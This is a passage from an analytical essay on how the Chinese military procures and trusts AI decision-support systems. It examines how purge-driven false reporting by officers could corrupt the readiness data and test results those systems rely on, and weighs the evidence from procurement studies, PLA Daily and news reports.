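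Several requests concerned advice to commanders. One was for a display of major international and domestic events to support situation analysis, and another was for software to predict how certain kinds of event would develop. At least one was meant to help operational-level commanders plan responses to such events. Other requests covered a "collaborative tactical cloud" for fire support and reconnaissance, or control of more than 80 airborne assets at once over more than 200 miles. The targeting requests were mostly for finding, locating and tracking targets.

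Probasco and colleagues report no request for a system that explains its recommendations, shows how confident it is or records when a commander overrules it. They do describe other requests with demanding accuracy requirements. One surveillance request was for cameras that could identify a face turned 60 degrees away with up to 97% accuracy. Another was for a deepfake detector with four detection models and three sets of test data. The PLA evidently knows how to ask suppliers for reliability, at least when testers can check a system's output against a known answer, which they can't do for a judgment such as the best way to cross a river.

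The study by Probasco and colleagues does not show that the PLA doesn't care about explanations. They deliberately did not count requests by technique or task, because many were too vague or covered several at once. If 1 percent of the 9,000 documents had contained requests for explainability, a study organised around sensors, targets and cyber operations could still have left out all 90. They also largely set aside requests about education and training, which they plan to analyse later. These would probably include any request for a simulator that deliberately gives officers bad advice.

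The public requests are also an unrepresentative sample. They include no classified documents, and a brigade's main command system is more likely to come from a state-owned defence company under a secret contract than from a start-up with a three-month deadline. If the PLA demands explanations from any system, it would be from a main command system. The requests are no longer online, and the study omits references to individual documents because they are sensitive, so other researchers can't easily check their contents.

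The requests contain some signs of distrust, mostly of people's conduct. One was for scores and early warnings about personnel based on the dangerous websites they had registered on, and others were for tools to detect gambling or the use of software that evades internet controls. Probasco and colleagues often couldn't tell whether the targets of these requests were PLA staff or civilians. Monitoring a soldier's phone fits NBR's worry about disloyalty better than it fits the idea that commanders make poor plans.

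### Trucks that exist only on paper

Lim's most original argument is that officers who have watched superiors disappear have a strong reason to write reports that please those above them, and that these reports become data for the AI systems meant to make up for poor human judgement. On 24 January 2026, the Defence Ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. By then, five of the six members whom Xi had appointed to the commission in 2022 were gone. The commission still had only one general in late October, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

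Suppose the brigade's transport battalion has 40 trucks and reports 36 of them ready, but only 27 will start. The crossing needs 108 truckloads, and each round trip takes 50 minutes. With 36 trucks, the system calculates three trips, so a crossing that begins at 3:00 ends at 5:30, half an hour before dawn. With 27 trucks, it takes four trips and ends at 6:20, in daylight. Plan A's score of 0.87 is wrong because of the inaccurate report, without any enemy action or software error.

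This weakens the system's timings, which seemed the safest part of its advice. They depend on the PLA's own people and equipment, so a commander might trust them even while doubting the system's picture of the enemy. Those same people write these reports, and small exaggerations add up. If a battalion is 70% ready and each of four headquarters raises the figure by a twentieth as it passes upwards, the figure that reaches the top is about 85%.

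A commander can know that the figures are false and still be unable to say so. If the brigade commander signed the inflated truck return last month, rejecting plan A for lack of trucks means admitting that the return was false. It may be safer to approve the plan and, if it fails, blame the mud.

The idea that pleasing reports could mislead Chinese military AI predates Lim. FPRI warned in March 2025 that AI trained on censored intelligence could leave Beijing with an inflated sense of its strength before a war over Taiwan, but it offered little evidence. Lim adds the purges as a cause and searches the military's own newspaper for any sign that its writers have noticed the problem.

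PLA Daily covers both the quality of data for AI and the problem of false reporting. About 340 articles link AI to the quality or governance of data. The annual count rose from 9 in 2018 to 77 in 2025, and there were another 71 in the first half of 2026. Some explain that skewed training data could make a model direct fire at secondary targets. The term for data fabrication (数据造假) appeared 6 times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026, and terms for false or concealed reporting appear in 50 to 70 articles a year. Well over a hundred articles discuss AI and the integrity of data together, but Lim found none that connects the pressure of the purges to the data that military AI would use. The articles that mentioned both false reporting and AI were about civilian statistics, enemy manipulation or technical flaws.

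A keyword search can miss an oblique remark, but Lim tried several wordings, and finding nothing in so many articles is fairly convincing. Lim says that the connection between units' false reporting and bad data for AI may be unpublishable, or that nobody may have noticed it, and that open sources can't settle which. The first explanation seems much more likely. Disciplinary regulations that the Central Military Commission issued at the end of 2025 warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", so the leadership knows that units lie. PLA Daily's writers know that bad data ruins a model. It would be strange if no officer had connected the two.

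Lim's further claim that an army cannot address what it can't discuss in its own press is too strong, because the PLA also has classified journals, internal meetings and discipline inspectors. A logistics officer can improve the data by making every unit photograph its trucks, without mentioning a purge. But the silence in the press does prevent open argument about causes, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone is fixing the problem.

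The effect of the purges could also go either way, because an officer may fear punishment for lying as well as for bad news. Suppose an officer who honestly reports 27 trucks has a 10% chance of being dismissed, while one who falsely reports 36 has a 5% chance of being caught by an inspector. If being caught also means dismissal, lying is safer, until more inspections raise the chance of being caught to, say, 20%. Lim's argument requires that officers' fear of reporting bad news has grown more than their fear of inspectors. That is plausible, but no outsider has measured it.

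Lim also writes that a model "necessarily inherits" the distortions in its data, but it can avoid this if somebody records what happened afterwards. A model trained on several years of crossings might learn that battalions reporting 36 trucks usually arrive with 27, and adjust its timings. Fabricated exercise results would prevent this correction, because the record would show 36 trucks arriving on time.

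### Sensors and test results

Lim expects much less of this problem in systems that work from sensor data, such as those for targeting, image recognition and tracking submarines. These systems don't rely on reports from people who might falsify them to protect their careers. Many of the requests in the procurement study are for such systems, so falsified reports threaten only part of what the PLA wants. Falsified reports matter most for decision support that draws on readiness, logistics and personnel records, which is also the kind of AI that might compensate for weak commanders.

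The planner at the river uses both drone data and officers' reports. An enemy can place decoys where the drones will detect them, and a frightened officer can report trucks that don't exist. A tracker in each truck's engine would make false reports harder, though someone would still have to install it honestly.

Sensors don't protect the test results, however. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman 2026), a study of PLA weaknesses for the American think tank CSIS, lists ways in which corruption might harm the PLA in combat, including falsified training certifications, invented logistics and maintenance records, and falsified evaluation and proficiency reports. Its evidence comes partly from interviews with military personnel in the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who have dealt with the PLA directly. They can judge how a Chinese ship manoeuvres, but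 they are less likely to have seen its maintenance records.

An officer in charge of an AI project has the same incentive to report success as one in charge of trucks. Suppose the system chose the right plan in 65 of 100 test problems, but the project's officers reported 80. A commander who chooses correctly 70% of the time without the system, and who believes the report, will follow a system that is less accurate than their own judgement. The commander over-trusts the system despite having calibrated their trust to the available figures. None of the proposed training or displays would help, because they would all use the same false number.

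### The enthusiasts

Plenty of Chinese military writing is simply enthusiastic about AI, so someone who reads only about trust and overreliance could get the misleading impression that Chinese officers are mostly anxious about it. In 2025, about 94% of the PLA Daily articles that mentioned AI, unmanned systems or intelligentization did not affirm the commander's final authority, though most of them probably had no occasion to.

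Bloomberg reported in August 2026 on two articles in *China Military Science*, a leading Chinese defence journal. In one, Major General Zhu, who heads the PLA's army engineering university, called for collecting huge amounts of battlefield data so that commanders can see the situation in real time. Zhu also wanted algorithms to produce optimal plans and AI to automate decision-making in real time. In the other, according to Bloomberg, scholars from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology proposed strengthening joint human-machine decision-making, with algorithms helping commanders process information and develop plans.

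The second article is consistent with PLA Daily's promise, but the word "automate" is harder to reconcile with it. Zhu may have meant small, fast decisions, such as which interceptor to fire at which missile. Bloomberg's account is a paraphrase, and translation from Chinese can change a verb's meaning considerably. Still, a general heading a PLA university endorsed more automation under his own name in the same year that PLA Daily warned against machines that flatter.

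PLA Daily publishes both enthusiasm and caution about AI. Liu (2026) reported that in April 2026 the newspaper urged the PLA to integrate AI faster and described AI-driven warfare as at a "turning point", citing the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. In July, Xi Jinping called for wider military use of AI and autonomous technology at a study session of the Politburo, the party's top governing body. An officer who wanted to please superiors that summer would have found it much easier to propose a new AI system than to explain why commanders should reject its advice.

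Warnings about AI in Chinese military publications are hard to weigh against praise for it, because either may have been written for reasons other than experience. A warning about overreliance may come from an officer who has seen it happen, or a careful author may have added it to an enthusiastic article as self-protection. Praise may reflect experience with a good system, or it may echo a speech by Xi. Counting articles can't distinguish these possibilities, and most of the articles contain no case that a reader could check.

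### From print to practice

Authors also have reasons to leave things out. CSET's 2024 journal study already took into account that criticism can harm careers, and that risk has probably grown. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) describes purges in the defence industry and personnel changes in military research organisations, which employ many of the people who write about AI. It also notes that PLA commentary on how the United States uses AI in war has increased. An article about American overreliance might be a study of an opponent, propaganda, or a safe way to raise a Chinese problem, and readers can rarely tell which from the text alone.

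Censorship can hide enthusiasm for AI as well as doubts about it. An officer who thought that software should replace weak brigade commanders would contradict years of PLA Daily articles, and might keep quiet. The near absence of this view from Lim's articles is therefore only weak evidence that nobody holds it.

Researchers can unknowingly treat published claims as proof of what people in the PLA believe. Wang and colleagues conclude from articles and public statements by senior officers that many PLA decision-makers are starting to recognise how hard it will be to integrate AI. The senior officers' statements partly support this. But a journal article by an engineer shows what the engineer was willing to sign and an editor was willing to print, and decision-makers may never have read it.

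News about actual systems fills only part of the gap. In August 2026 China unveiled an "intelligent strike planning system" that helps commanders and pilots prioritise targets and allocate resources, according to Semafor's *China's military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026). This shows that decision support has moved beyond journal articles, at least to the stage of a public announcement. We would learn far more about trust from knowing whether commanders can change the order of the targets, and what happens to those who do.

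An older report has a similar gap. In *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, Stephen Chen writes that China forbids AI to lead the armed forces and that the virtual commander stays inside a laboratory at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College. That ban would not cover a planner like the one at the river, which only recommends, even if the commander approved its first choice every night for a year.

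NBR concludes that nobody can accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI, because reliable information is lacking. It suggests using civilian AI for decision-making in China as a proxy for what the military might be able to build. That could work for assessing the technology, but it would reveal very little about how much military users rely on it, because a delivery company can see the same day that its software picked bad routes, whereas an army may not discover its software's mistakes until it fights a war.

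Even basic facts about the PLA's commanders can be hard to establish. In August, CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported that acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to fill many senior posts. In November, The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) described how observers identified the new theatre commanders, who are among the country's most senior officers, from insignia and seating at a meeting in Beijing. Outsiders are much less likely to learn that a brigade commander rejected plan A on an exercise, or whether that commander kept the post afterwards.
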